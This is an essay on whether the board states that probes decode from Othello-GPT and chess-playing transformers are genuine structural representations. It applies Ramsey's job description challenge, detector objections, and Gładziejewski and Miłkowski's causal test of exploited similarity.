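# Are decoded board states structural representations? Ramsey's job description challenge applied to Othello- and chess-playing transformers

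## The question and the networks it is asked about

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the squares played so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it in *Emergent World Representations* to see what a network can learn from sequences alone. It receives no picture or table of the board, and nobody programmed the rules into it. Yet researchers can work out from the numbers inside the network partway through a game which squares are black, white or empty. They can recover the position in much the same way from small networks trained on written chess games.

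Two accounts of the network's internals fit this fact. The network may contain something like a map, with internal states that relate to one another roughly as the squares of the board do, in a way that affects which move it picks. Or it may contain many separate responses, such as one for a black disc on c4 and another for a white disc on c4, whose relations to one another don't affect which move it picks. An observer could also read the position from sixty-four lamps, each wired to one square and arranged in any order, given a list of which lamp goes with which square. The philosopher William Ramsey argued that a state counts as a representation if it works as a map, but not if it merely responds to something. On that view, whether Othello-GPT represents a board at all depends on which account is correct.

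### Othello in six moves

Othello has an eight-by-eight board, with columns a to h from left to right and rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. Play starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* requires every move to outflank at least one opposing disc. A move outflanks opposing discs when they form an unbroken line along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the same colour. The player must then flip all the outflanked discs, in every direction, to their own colour. A player who cannot outflank any disc passes.

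*Rules and notation*, the first chapter of a beginner's book on the game, works through the opening f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. After the first five of those moves the board looks like this (B for black, W for white), and White is to play:

```
    a b c d e f g h
 1  . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . .
 3  . . . . B . . .
 4  . . . W B W . .
 5  . . . B B W . .
 6  . . . . B W . .
 7  . . . . . . . .
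 8  . . . . . . . .
```

White has six legal moves: c5, d2, d3, d6, d7 and f2. White can play c5 because the black discs on d5 and e5 lie between that square and the white disc on f5, three squares to its right. The move turns both black discs white. If f5 were black, the line of black discs would run to the empty square g5, and White could not play c5. White would also lose d3 and d7, which each depend on f5 along a diagonal.

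But Black opened the game on f5. The disc there is white only because White played f4 on the fourth move and caught it between f4 and f6. Anyone who noted only that Black played f5 would get c5 wrong. The disc on e5 changes colour more often. It starts white, turns black on the first move, white on the second, black on the third, and white again when White plays c5. Nobody ever places a disc on e5, because the game starts with one there, so e5 never appears in the record of moves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda judged the position much harder to compute in Othello than in chess because a single move can recolour distant discs.

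### What Othello-GPT is

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and moves in Othello-GPT. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. No token gives a disc's colour or marks a pass, so the network has to infer which player made each move.

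Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games of random legal moves. Given the start of a game, the network assigns a probability to each of the 60 squares as the next move, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the move that followed. The weights and the vectors that stand for the tokens start out random, so nothing initially marks c4 as closer to c5 than to h8.

Because its training games were played at random, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In the position above, the ideal output is one sixth on each of White's six squares and zero everywhere else. The network's task is therefore to pick out legal moves, not to win. Li and colleagues also trained a version on records of human games, about 140,000 before they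 set some aside for testing. That version faces a different task, because strong players do not choose among legal moves at random.

The network has eight layers and about 25 million adjustable weights. At each point in the game, and after each layer, its state is a list of 512 numbers, called an activation vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that such a list is usually treated as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, with each number as a coordinate. Two states can then be near each other or far apart, and one can lie in a particular direction from another.

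The layers do not replace this vector. They add to it. If $x^{0}$ is the learned vector for the latest move and $\Delta^{l}$ is what layer $l$ contributes, then

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \Delta^{l},$$

and the vector after layer eight is the original plus eight contributions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. It does so in two steps: an attention step, which brings in information from the streams of earlier moves, and then a small feed-forward network, which works on the current vector alone. Whatever the vector for the latest move contains about the earlier ones must have arrived through attention. After the eighth layer, a last linear step turns the vector into scores for the 60 squares.

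Information that a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. The design does not reserve any of the stream's 512 entries for particular squares. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. Anyone looking for the board should therefore expect to find it in directions through the space rather than in single entries, such as one number for e5.

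### Probes and edits

The standard tool for the hunt is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train separately from the network. They run the network on many games, record its activation vectors, and use an ordinary program to compute the true board state (the contents of every square) at each point. The probe then learns to predict the contents of one square from the vector. The simplest sort is linear:

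$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

For Othello, the matrix $W$ has three sets of 512 weights, one each for empty, black and white. Each set defines a direction, the probe scores how far $x$ extends along it, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. Each of the 64 squares has its own probe. A non-linear probe adds a layer of computation between $x$ and the output.

That extra layer makes the probe more powerful, but Nanda warns that a probe may compute the feature it seems to read. In the extreme case, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, and its accuracy would then show only that the activations contained the moves. One safeguard is to keep the probe weak. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, relies on the fact that a board position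 is not a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe could not compute the position from the moves by itself. Another safeguard is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results.

Even a trustworthy probe shows only that the information is present. It might be a by-product that no later layer uses. Researchers therefore also edit the activation vector so that it encodes different contents for some square, leave the list of moves unchanged, and run the remaining layers. In the position above, they might change f5 from white to black. If the later layers use the edited state, the probabilities of c5, d3 and d7 should fall to zero, leaving d2, d6 and f2 with a third each.

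There is more than one way to carry out an edit. Karvonen adds a multiple of a direction taken from a probe,

$$x' = x + \alpha p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the direction for, say, a white pawn on c2, and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push. Li and colleagues instead nudge the vector in small steps until their probe reports the board they want. They repeat this at every layer from a chosen one onward, because activations that the first edit did not reach would otherwise feed the old position back in.

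### Two kinds of chess network

Researchers have opened up chess networks too, and these come in two kinds. Only one of them is in Othello-GPT's situation.

Networks of that kind learn from move records and have to infer where the pieces are. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a twelve-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games. Their notation gives each move's starting square and destination but doesn't name the piece. Suppose a game has gone e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and the next token is f1. The network now has to predict a destination. The legal ones are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6, because the piece on f1 is a bishop with one diagonal clear and the other blocked by a pawn. The record has not mentioned f1 or any bishop before this point.

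Karvonen's networks have eight or sixteen layers and learned from 16 million human games, one character at a time. The games are in notation such as "Nf3", which gives the piece and its destination but usually not the square it came from, so the information missing from the input is different. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess transformers of 86 million weights each on random, human and engine games. Half of the 24 were trained with a probe and rewarded for making the true board state readable, so a readable board in one of those is no surprise. Another six learned from the full set of legal moves at each step. The remaining six learned only from the next token, as Othello-GPT did.

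Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, is of the other kind, which receives the position as input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes this input as twelve eight-by-eight grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a fuller encoding of 112 grids, which also cover the seven previous positions and details such as castling rights. The network treats the 64 squares as 64 tokens, each with its own activation vector. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same arrangement in a more recent version. Each square also has a fixed list of the squares that some chess piece could reach from it in one move.

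Leela's designers gave it both the position and much of the board's geometry. Decoding the present position from its activations therefore shows little more than that the layers preserved the input, and if the 64 vectors turn out to have a board-like organisation, that is partly because the designers set them up that way. Leela can still help show whether a network carries information about moves that nobody has played yet, which is why Jenner and colleagues studied it.

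### Vehicle, target and consumer

Three terms from the philosophy of representation help state the question. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) starts from an ordinary map. The printed sheet is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. The territory is the target, what the vehicle is supposed to represent. The walker who uses the sheet to navigate is the consumer.

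Kenneth Li made the same division, without the vocabulary, in a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves. It lays out two kinds of birdseed in a grid on the windowsill, looks the seeds over, and calls out a legal move of its own. The seeds are the vehicle, the board indoors is the target, and the crow is the consumer. The parable makes the map too easy to recognise, because the seeds already lie in a grid. Activation vectors have no visible layout, and it is disputed whether the states for neighbouring squares stand in any board-like relation.

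In Othello-GPT, the candidate vehicle is a pattern of activation in the residual stream, and the consumer is whatever part of the network later reads that pattern. For a pattern present after layer four, the consumer is layers five to eight. A researcher who reads the pattern with a probe does not count as a consumer, because the probe is outside the network. Singh and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe a two-stage procedure in which the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to find legal moves. The stages are not sharply separated, since every layer both reads from the stream and writes to it.

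The target that the activations are supposed to represent is an abstract position, which the list of moves and the rules of Othello together determine. A program generated the 20 million training games, and no physical board was involved.

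## Ramsey's job description challenge: why detectors fail and maps pass

Calling an activation pattern a vehicle and a board position its target already assumes that the pattern represents the position. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what could justify such an assumption. He was writing about theories of human and animal minds, a decade before the first transformer, but artificial neural networks were a main focus of his criticism, and his argument applies to Othello-GPT with little change.

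### Pumps, sponges and compasses

In the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey imagines a theorist who claims that some organ contains a pump, which pumps by absorbing a certain chemical. But a pump moves material from one place to another, so the theorist has described a sponge. Ramsey thinks that people who study cognition often make this mistake with the word "representation", applying it to states that do some other job. His job description challenge asks them to say, in mechanical or computational terms, what a state does in its system that makes it a representation.

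To be a representation, the state must have a content, meaning that it is about something, and that content must bear on what the state does. Ramsey illustrates the two requirements with a compass. The needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. It serves as a representation because a walker consults it to find the way. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what a compass is for. Similarly, a probe can establish that a direction in the residual stream depends on what is on f5. That settles at most what the direction would be about, and leaves open whether it serves as a representation. Ramsey later argued, in *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2016), that some seemingly rival theories address different halves of this problem and can complement each other.

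The compass analogy is limited because a compass has a user with a mind, and a theory of how minds work can't rely on a small person inside the head to do the reading. A theory that keeps such a reader explains nothing, but one that removes the reader and lists only causes and effects may describe something nobody would recognise as representation. Ramsey finds this second problem in a definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, on which X designates Y for a process if the process's behaviour depends on Y when it takes X as input. When Ramsey's digestive system takes in a cold beer, its behaviour depends on what he ate earlier, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his last meal.

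Ramsey believes the ordinary concept of representation is a loose cluster of features with no common essence, and he offers no definition to replace it. Instead, he looks closely at how a state works and asks whether its role is recognisably representational, which he admits is a judgment call.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, holds that a scientific term need not fit the ordinary concept. Ramsey's book gives two replies to views of this kind. The first is a parody in which somebody announces a representational theory of disease, but the "representations" turn out to be viruses and bacteria, which explain the illness only as germs. The second is that the word brings expectations with it. For instance, people who posit representations expect to explain some errors as misrepresentations. The second reply is better because it doesn't rest on a feeling for the word.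 Anyone who explains an illegal move by Othello-GPT as a misrepresentation of square f5 is committed to the claim that the model represents f5.

### The firing pin

Ramsey's main example of something that is called a representation but doesn't do the job of one is the receptor, or detector. Neuroscientists say that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, because edges reliably make them fire, and that certain cells in a frog represent flies. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, describes a family of such ideas in neuroscience, neural network modelling and animal behaviour research, and argues that none of them meets the challenge.

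In its crude form, the idea counts too many things as representations. Fire reliably causes smoke, but smoke doesn't represent fire to anything. In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter version, in which a state represents a condition if it depends on that condition in a lawlike way and the system came to use the state because of that dependence. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes such a state as "set up to be set off by a stimulus". Dretske's version excludes smoke because nothing set it up this way.

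The firing pin of a gun meets both of Dretske's conditions for representation, as Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The pin reliably mediates between the pull of the trigger and the discharge of the round, and gunmakers put it there for that reason. Yet nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger. The links from trigger to pin to round already explain why the gun fires, and saying what the pin's movement means would explain nothing more. Ramsey concludes that a detector, as such, is a causal relay. Sprevak rejects much of Ramsey's larger argument but accepts that a state can satisfy Dretske's conditions without being a representation.

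One of Ramsey's objections to Dretske matters especially for trained networks. Dretske assumed that if a system takes up a component because it carries information, then carrying information is the component's function. Ramsey denies this. Gunmakers rely on the firing pin's movement depending on the trigger, but the pin's function is to strike the cartridge. Training is also a kind of selection. If Othello-GPT has a state that tracks the disc on f5, training presumably strengthened that state because the tracking improved predictions. That history would make the state a detector in Dretske's full sense, but on Ramsey's view it would not by itself make the state a representation.

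### The two notions Ramsey accepts

Ramsey argues that two notions of representation meet the challenge. Both come from what he calls the classical computational theory of cognition, the older view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules.

Input-output representation arises when a theorist explains a task by breaking it into smaller ones. Suppose a machine takes in numerals that stand for two numbers and puts out a numeral that stands for their product, and that it does this by repeated addition. The adding unit inside has its own inputs and outputs, and these must also represent numbers. Otherwise the unit would not be adding, and citing it would not explain how the machine multiplies.

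Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, thinks this gets the strategy backwards. On Morgan's reading, theorists break a task down to reach parts that no longer handle representations of the original subject matter, since that is how they get rid of the small person in the head. It is also unclear which tasks have natural parts. Addition is an obvious part of multiplication, but the corresponding parts of recognising a face are much less obvious.

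Structural representation is the notion behind maps and models. Ramsey asks the reader to imagine someone working out the relationships within a large family by writing down the names and joining them with arrows that mean "married to", "son or daughter of" and so on. The person can then follow the arrows to find relationships they didn't know about. These inferences are correct because the arrows connect the names in the same pattern in which marriage and descent connect the people. A machine could follow the arrows without knowing what a family is.

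The usual way to make "same pattern" exact is the mathematical notion of isomorphism. Take a mapping $\varphi$ that pairs each part of the model with exactly one part of the target and leaves nothing out. It preserves structure if, for every relation $R$ in the model, there is a relation $S$ in the target such that

$$R(a_i, a_j) \;\Rightarrow\; S(\varphi(a_i), \varphi(a_j)).$$

On a road map, $R$ might be "is left of" and $S$ "is west of". The two relations need not be the same, so activation vectors could share a board's structure without looking anything like a board. Morgan and others prefer homomorphism, a looser notion that lets several parts of one structure correspond to the same part of the other, and so allows for imperfect maps.

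Ramsey illustrates the contrast with detectors by comparing two cars without drivers that have to get round a bend in a walled track. The first has a rod on each corner of its front bumper. When the car drifts towards a wall, the wall pushes a rod in, and a motor turns the wheels away. The second has a rudder that runs along a groove of the same shape as the track. Where the groove bends, the rudder moves and turns the front wheels. Ramsey says that the rods are relays and that each stretch of the groove stands in for a stretch of track. The second car turns at the right places because the groove and the track have the same shape. An engineer could describe the groove, like the rods, as one cause among others, but that description would leave out this explanation.

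Structural similarity is easy to find, however. Sprevak points out that the letters in a car's registration can have the same structure as the letters in a dog's name, though neither represents the other, and that a crude map of the UK can represent the UK without being isomorphic to it. Ramsey answers that what a model represents depends on what the researcher wants to explain. On this view, a map in a rat's brain is about the rat's surroundings because the researcher is explaining how the rat finds its way. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then not have been about anything in particular until scientists studied them. Causal links between the map and the surroundings, and the rat's use of the map, look like better candidates for determining what the map is about. Philosophers also want the notion of structural representation to show sceptics that representations explain something, and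 to stop the word "representation" from applying to nearly everything. Artiga (2026) argues that it's unclear whether the notion can do this on any reading.

### Was there a revolution in reverse?

Ramsey concludes more broadly that what most neural network models and much of neuroscience posit as representations are detectors. He compares the word "representation" to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy needed solid spheres to hold the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's system the stars stood still and needed nothing to hold them, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey concludes that the newer theories of cognition misdescribe some of their parts, not that the theories are false.

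Ramsey also rejects the idea that a network represents tacitly, through know-how spread across its connection weights, because he thinks such know-how is just a set of dispositions. Together, these verdicts suggested to him that cognitive science, which had broken with behaviourism by positing inner representations, was drifting back towards it in what he called a "revolution in reverse".

Garzón and Rodríguez disputed this history in 2009. As Morgan recounts, they pointed to statistical analyses of trained networks in which distances between inner activation patterns reflect relations between things in the network's task. One of their examples, a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family trees in 1986, is awkward for Ramsey. The network could infer relationships that it did not already have. If a family diagram counts as a structural representation because of its pattern, a network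 whose inner space has the same pattern seems to count too.

Ramsey anticipated something like this and wrote that clusters among a network's responses don't show that the responses serve as representations. Garzón and Rodríguez reply that he looks at units one at a time when he should look at the relations among patterns. They are right about where to look, but a chart of distances between patterns doesn't show whether any later part of the network uses those distances. Similar inputs could easily produce similar activations as a by-product.

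They also argue that maps fail the challenge. If a map is cut into squares and reassembled in the wrong order, a secret agent who has memorised the right order can still navigate by it. So a map can guide someone successfully without directly fitting the land, and they conclude that talk of a natural fit makes no sense apart from somebody who uses the map. Cognitive science made no U-turn if they are right about networks, because it never gave up representations, or if they are right about maps, because it never had the kind that Ramsey credits it with.

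The groove example makes their second argument hard to accept in full, because the car has no map-reader and would still hit the wall if someone rearranged the groove. But the agent's memorised key is a real problem, because a network's later layers could hold a similar key, and then we couldn't tell from good performance whether the inner codes are arranged like a map.

Neuroscience also supports the critics. In *Structural representations and brain*, Shagrir argues that models of the system that controls eye movements posit structural representations. In these models, a network's activity settles at one of a range of points, and the range mirrors the possible positions of the eyes. Morgan adds that models of this general type are common in the field. Ramsey allowed for exceptions, but these seem too numerous to count as exceptions, so his history is probably wrong. His challenge still stands,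 because a network with structural representations would meet it on his own terms.

### Attempts to keep detectors

Sprevak thinks Ramsey is wrong to judge detectors in isolation. A face detector in the brain belongs to a wider model of the world, and its activity stands in for a face when the animal reasons. The detector could get its content from a causal link and its representational role from its use in that model. This is a fair objection to comparing detectors with a firing pin, which is not part of any such model. But anyone who makes the objection must then show that the wider model exists and is more than a large collection of relays.

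In *Representation Re-construed*, Mikio Akagi defends scientists' habit of calling receptors representations. Akagi proposes that researchers apply the receptor notion only to things they see as organisms. Seeing something as an organism, in Akagi's sense, means believing that it has goals and that mechanisms inside it produce behaviour that promotes them. A state then represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and the state belongs to one of those mechanisms. People readily see frogs as organisms, so a frog's fly-detecting cells represent flies, but they don't see guns that way, so a firing pin represents nothing. Herbert, a 1980s robot that collected soda cans around a laboratory at MIT, falls in between, and Akagi expects people to be more willing to speak of its representations the more willing they are to see it as a creature.

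This explains why no neuroscientist says that guns have representations. But it is an account of when people use the word, and Akagi says it isn't meant to separate real representations from the rest. It gives little help with Othello-GPT, which is at least as marginal a case as Herbert. Someone who thinks of the network as a player trying to find legal moves will call its detectors representations, and someone who thinks of it as a formula won't, even if they agree about everything inside it.

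Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, extends the challenge to states that direct action, such as intentions and motor commands, and takes no side on detectors. The counterpart of a detector is a trigger, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. Causing an outcome isn't enough to represent it. The heart's contractions, for example, distribute oxygen but don't command the blood to distribute it. For Ward, a directive state is a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and can produce that outcome through different behaviours. A state in the brain's premotor cortex that produces grasping qualifies, because it can produce it with different fingers and from different starting positions. "Specific" means roughly that fine changes in the state make fine changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain activity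 that merely keeps a person upright while they throw a ball.

Othello-GPT's last linear step gives each of the 60 playable squares a direction that raises that square's score. These directions guide the model's output, and by Ward's standard the one for c5 is a trigger because it can act in only one way. A state that tracks the disc on f5 is different because it is about the current board. Ward's more general idea is still relevant to that state. Ward thinks it is useful to call a state a representation when it helps a system keep something constant while other things vary. Many sequences of moves leave a white disc on f5, and a state that responds the same way to all of them achieves that kind of constancy.

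That counts in the state's favour, but Ward concedes that the standard is hard to enforce. Anyone who divides behaviour finely enough can find constancy almost anywhere. Counted that finely, a heart that beats at 80 and then at 90 beats per minute has two ways of moving blood. Ward suggests that either the purpose of the explanation or the consumer of the state could determine which differences matter, but sees difficulties with both.

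### One direction for each square

Suppose that Othello-GPT encodes the position in the simplest way a probe could reveal. Each square has three directions, for black, white and empty, and no relation among the 192 directions affects the network's moves. The direction for white on f5 becomes active whenever the moves so far leave a white disc there. In the example position, it helps the network predict c5 as a legal move. Training produced this direction because it tracks the disc. On Ramsey's argument, it and the other 191 would all be relays, like the rods in the car.

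Perfect decoding would not change this verdict, because responding reliably is what makes something a detector. A successful edit would not change it either. Switching f5 from white to black and seeing c5 drop out of the predicted moves is much like pushing one of the car's rods by hand. It shows that the state has effects, but relays have effects too. So if Ramsey is right, accurate probes and successful edits can both occur in a network that contains no representation of the board.

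Such a network would still have to respect the geometry of Othello, but that geometry could be in the weights of the later layers, which might have learned case by case which combinations of discs permit which moves. Ramsey would call that a disposition. Nor can he count the 64 squares' states as a map of the board just because the pattern of active states matches the pattern of discs. The warning lights on a dashboard match the state of an engine in the same way, so detectors would then count as maps too. Morgan argues that no careful definition can separate maps from detectors.

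The network might instead qualify through input-output representation. If the early layers work out the position and the later layers use it to work out the legal moves, then the decoded state is the output of one subtask and the input to the next, like the numerals that pass through the adding unit. This requires the two stages to be real parts of the computation, which is uncertain because the network doesn't separate them sharply. The same argument would apply equally well to sixty-four lamps in any order, so it can't settle whether the network contains a map.

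For the directions to form a structural representation, the relations among them would have to mirror relations among the squares, and the network's choice of moves would have to depend on the relations among the directions. The car depends on the shape of the groove in this way, so reshaping the groove would send it into the wall. The system with the lamps doesn't depend on how they are arranged, and it would work as before if someone shuffled them with their wires still attached.

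## The tests: what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require of a structural representation

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski based a causal test on contrasts like the one between the car's groove and the shuffled lamps. Applying the test to a network takes some preparation, because it isn't obvious what the arrangement of a set of activation vectors is, or how to disturb it without disturbing everything else.

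### Mappings that preserve relations

A structural correspondence is a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves a pattern of relations. The earlier formula for maps ran in one direction, from relations in the model to relations in the target, but it helps to require both directions. If $V$ is a relation among vehicles, $H$ is a relation among targets and $f$ assigns a target to each vehicle, then for every pair of vehicles $v_i$ and $v_j$,

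$$V(v_i, v_j) \iff H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

Missing relations then count as well. On a railway map, the lack of a line between two dots should mean that no track joins the two stations.

Three squares in a row are enough for an example. Take c4, d4 and e4, and let $H$ be "shares an edge with". It holds between c4 and d4 and between d4 and e4, but not between c4 and e4. Now take three activation vectors with two numbers each instead of 512:

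$$p = (0, 0), \quad q = (3, 4), \quad r = (3, 9).$$

The distance from $p$ to $q$ is 5, the distance from $q$ to $r$ is also 5, and the distance from $p$ to $r$ is about 9.5. Let $V$ be the relation "lies within 6 of". If $p$ stands for c4, $q$ for d4 and $r$ for e4, then $V$ and $H$ agree on all three pairs, even though the vectors don't lie in a straight line and distance between vectors differs from distance on a board. If $p$ stood for d4 and $q$ for c4, the two relations would agree on only one of the three pairs. Real correspondences seldom hold for every pair, so it makes sense to speak of degrees of correspondence, and the share of pairs on which the relations agree is one crude way to measure them.

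The correspondence would also be perfect if $p$ stood for e4 and $r$ for c4, because reversing the row leaves the pattern of neighbours unchanged. For a whole board, eight assignments of vectors to squares fit equally well, since rotating or reflecting the board also preserves that pattern. Something else has to determine which vector goes with which square, and the obvious candidate is covariation between each vector and what happens on its square.

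### Why correspondences come cheap

A worse difficulty is that structural correspondences are almost impossible to avoid, as the examples of the car's registration and the dog's name suggested. The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) against Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know only the structure of the unperceived physical world.

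Newman pointed out that if the relations on the two sides needn't be alike, any collection with the right number of things has any structure you like. So when we say that the physical world has a certain structure under some relation or other, we say little more than how many things it contains.

The proof pairs the vehicles with the targets in any way and defines $V$ as the relation that holds between two vehicles exactly when $H$ holds between their targets. The correspondence is then perfect by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that this works because the usual mathematical definition counts any set of pairs as a relation. Sixty-four vectors form 2,016 pairs, so there are $2^{2016}$ ways to choose which pairs are related. One of those choices matches the neighbour relation on an Othello board, whatever the vectors are and whichever squares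 they stand for.

Allowing only relations that can be defined without first looking at the board, such as distance between vectors, helps, but the restriction is still weak. In a space of 512 dimensions, almost any 64 vectors, even random ones, have a linear projection onto a plane that puts each one exactly at the row and column of its assigned square. A researcher who chooses the projection after seeing the vectors can therefore reproduce the board's layout even if they are random. To show anything more, the researcher would have to fit the projection on some squares and predict the positions of others.

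Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, points out that systems often contain a clear isomorphism that they don't rely on. Shea concludes that only a correspondence that the system uses can help make something a representation.

### Similarity as a cause of success

To explain what "using" a correspondence means, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski start from the everyday idea that someone found their way because they had an accurate map. They take this to mean that the similarity between the map and the land caused the success.

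Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take their notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed X alone would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not coincide with another cause of Y. A barometer's needle falls before rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, so the needle's fall doesn't cause the rain.

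Let X be the degree of structural similarity between vehicle and target, and let Y be the degree of success. A system exploits the similarity if raising X would raise Y and lowering X would lower Y. In the example with three squares, an experimenter could lower X from 1 to 1/3 by swapping the vectors for c4 and d4.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define success by function, so it can apply even when the user is a piece of machinery with no goals of its own. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping contributes to circulation, so a heart fails if it pumps badly, not if it is quiet. They accept any scientifically respectable measure of success, such as how often the system performs well or how likely it is to do so. For Othello-GPT, Y could be the share of probability it assigns to legal moves.

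Gładziejewski and Miłkowski limit the claim to a certain range of X, the degree of similarity. Useful maps leave things out, because a map that copied everything would take too much work to make and use. An internal model that fits past data too closely also predicts new data worse. So beyond some point, more similarity stops helping and may do harm. An experimenter who improves a correspondence and sees no improvement in performance has therefore learned little, and would learn more by damaging the correspondence.

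Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat. Place cells in its hippocampus each fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and cells for nearby spots tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing resembles the layout of the surroundings. Rats learn and store separate maps for separate mazes, and can find food in a familiar maze without landmarks. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it knows and distorting the pattern of joint firing by a measured amount. If the rat exploits the resemblance, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

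They add that the intervention should affect performance only because it changes the similarity. A drug that stopped the place cells from firing would also leave the rat lost, but it would remove the vehicles, so we would learn nothing about their arrangement. The equivalent mistake with a network would be to scramble its activations so badly that the later layers could no longer separate one square's state from another's.

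### Changing what a system does and changing whether it succeeds

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski separate what a system does from whether it succeeds. They do this to reply to an objection about similarity. We can change how well a map fits a maze only by changing the map or the maze, so it may seem simpler to say that the map's own structure, rather than its similarity to the maze, causes the rat's success.

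A rat might have an internal map that fits one of two mazes, one with food down the left branch and the other with food down the right.

| | Food on the left | Food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the left-food maze | turns left, finds food | turns left, finds nothing |
| Map of the right-food maze | turns right, finds nothing | turns right, finds food |

The map alone determines which way the rat turns, but whether the rat eats depends on whether the map fits the maze. Replacing one map with the other can help the rat, harm it or, if the experimenter also moves the food, make no difference to whether it eats.

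Woodward requires causal relations to be systematic, so that particular values of X go with particular values of Y, and to hold across a range of circumstances. The relation between the map's structure and success fails both requirements, since it reverses when the food moves. Similarity between the map and the maze is related to success in the way Woodward requires, because similarity already reflects changes in the maze.

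This is a good answer, and it helps describe edits to Othello-GPT. If researchers edit the network's activations to switch f5 from white to black, and the network stops predicting c5, its prediction is wrong for the game it received, where c5 is still legal. The researchers call the edit a success because the prediction fits the board they wrote in. Whether the prediction is right therefore depends on which board we compare it with, though the edit changed the network's behavior either way.

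But the reply doesn't show that the match has to be between relations. The same table can be drawn for a smoke alarm, with "silent" and "ringing" for the rows and "no fire" and "fire" for the columns. The alarm is a detector, but its success also depends on a fit between its state and the world, so some further condition is needed to distinguish it from a map.

### The thermostat with its shapes in the wrong order

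Detectors can have structure too. A simple thermostat contains a strip made of two metals, which bends as the room warms and so controls the furnace. The strip is a detector because it responds to temperature and has a useful effect. But its possible shapes are also ordered in the same way as the temperatures, so its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. Morgan's claim that no definition separates maps from detectors rests on similarities of this kind.

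Gładziejewski and Miłkowski respond by imagining a thermostat strip whose shapes are out of order, so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat can still work regardless of how the shapes compare, as long as 33 °C reliably produces that shape and the shape puts the furnace into a state that suits 33 °C. A driver, by contrast, relies on how places are arranged on a road map, and will set off in the wrong direction if Berlin is printed next to Madrid.

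Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, draws the same contrast between using vehicles and using the relations between them. Someone could use a map of Europe as a list, with one dot for each city. To travel from Paris to Berlin, they would also need the distances and directions between the dots. Artiga then asks of several biological cases whether weakening the correspondence between relations would make the animal less successful.

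Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose an injection made such a cell fire 100 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, instead of 50 times. The cricket would escape just as often if the cell still switched on and off at the right moments. Similarly, a biologist could explain how a light-sensitive cell with many firing rates does its job by listing every rate, the light intensity that produces it and the effect it has, without comparing one rate with another.

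Artiga's most instructive case looks far more like a map. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. One hypothesis is that this layout saves energy, because cells for nearby points need strong connections and shorter connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, someone could move the cells around with their connections intact and the animal would see just as well. Its visual system would not be using the correspondence between the layout and the field of view, even though that correspondence is real.

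Artiga replies to philosophers such as Garzón and Shagrir who find structural representations in neural networks that a network's vectors could be like this. These philosophers still need a case in which weakening only the correspondence between relations makes a network perform worse.

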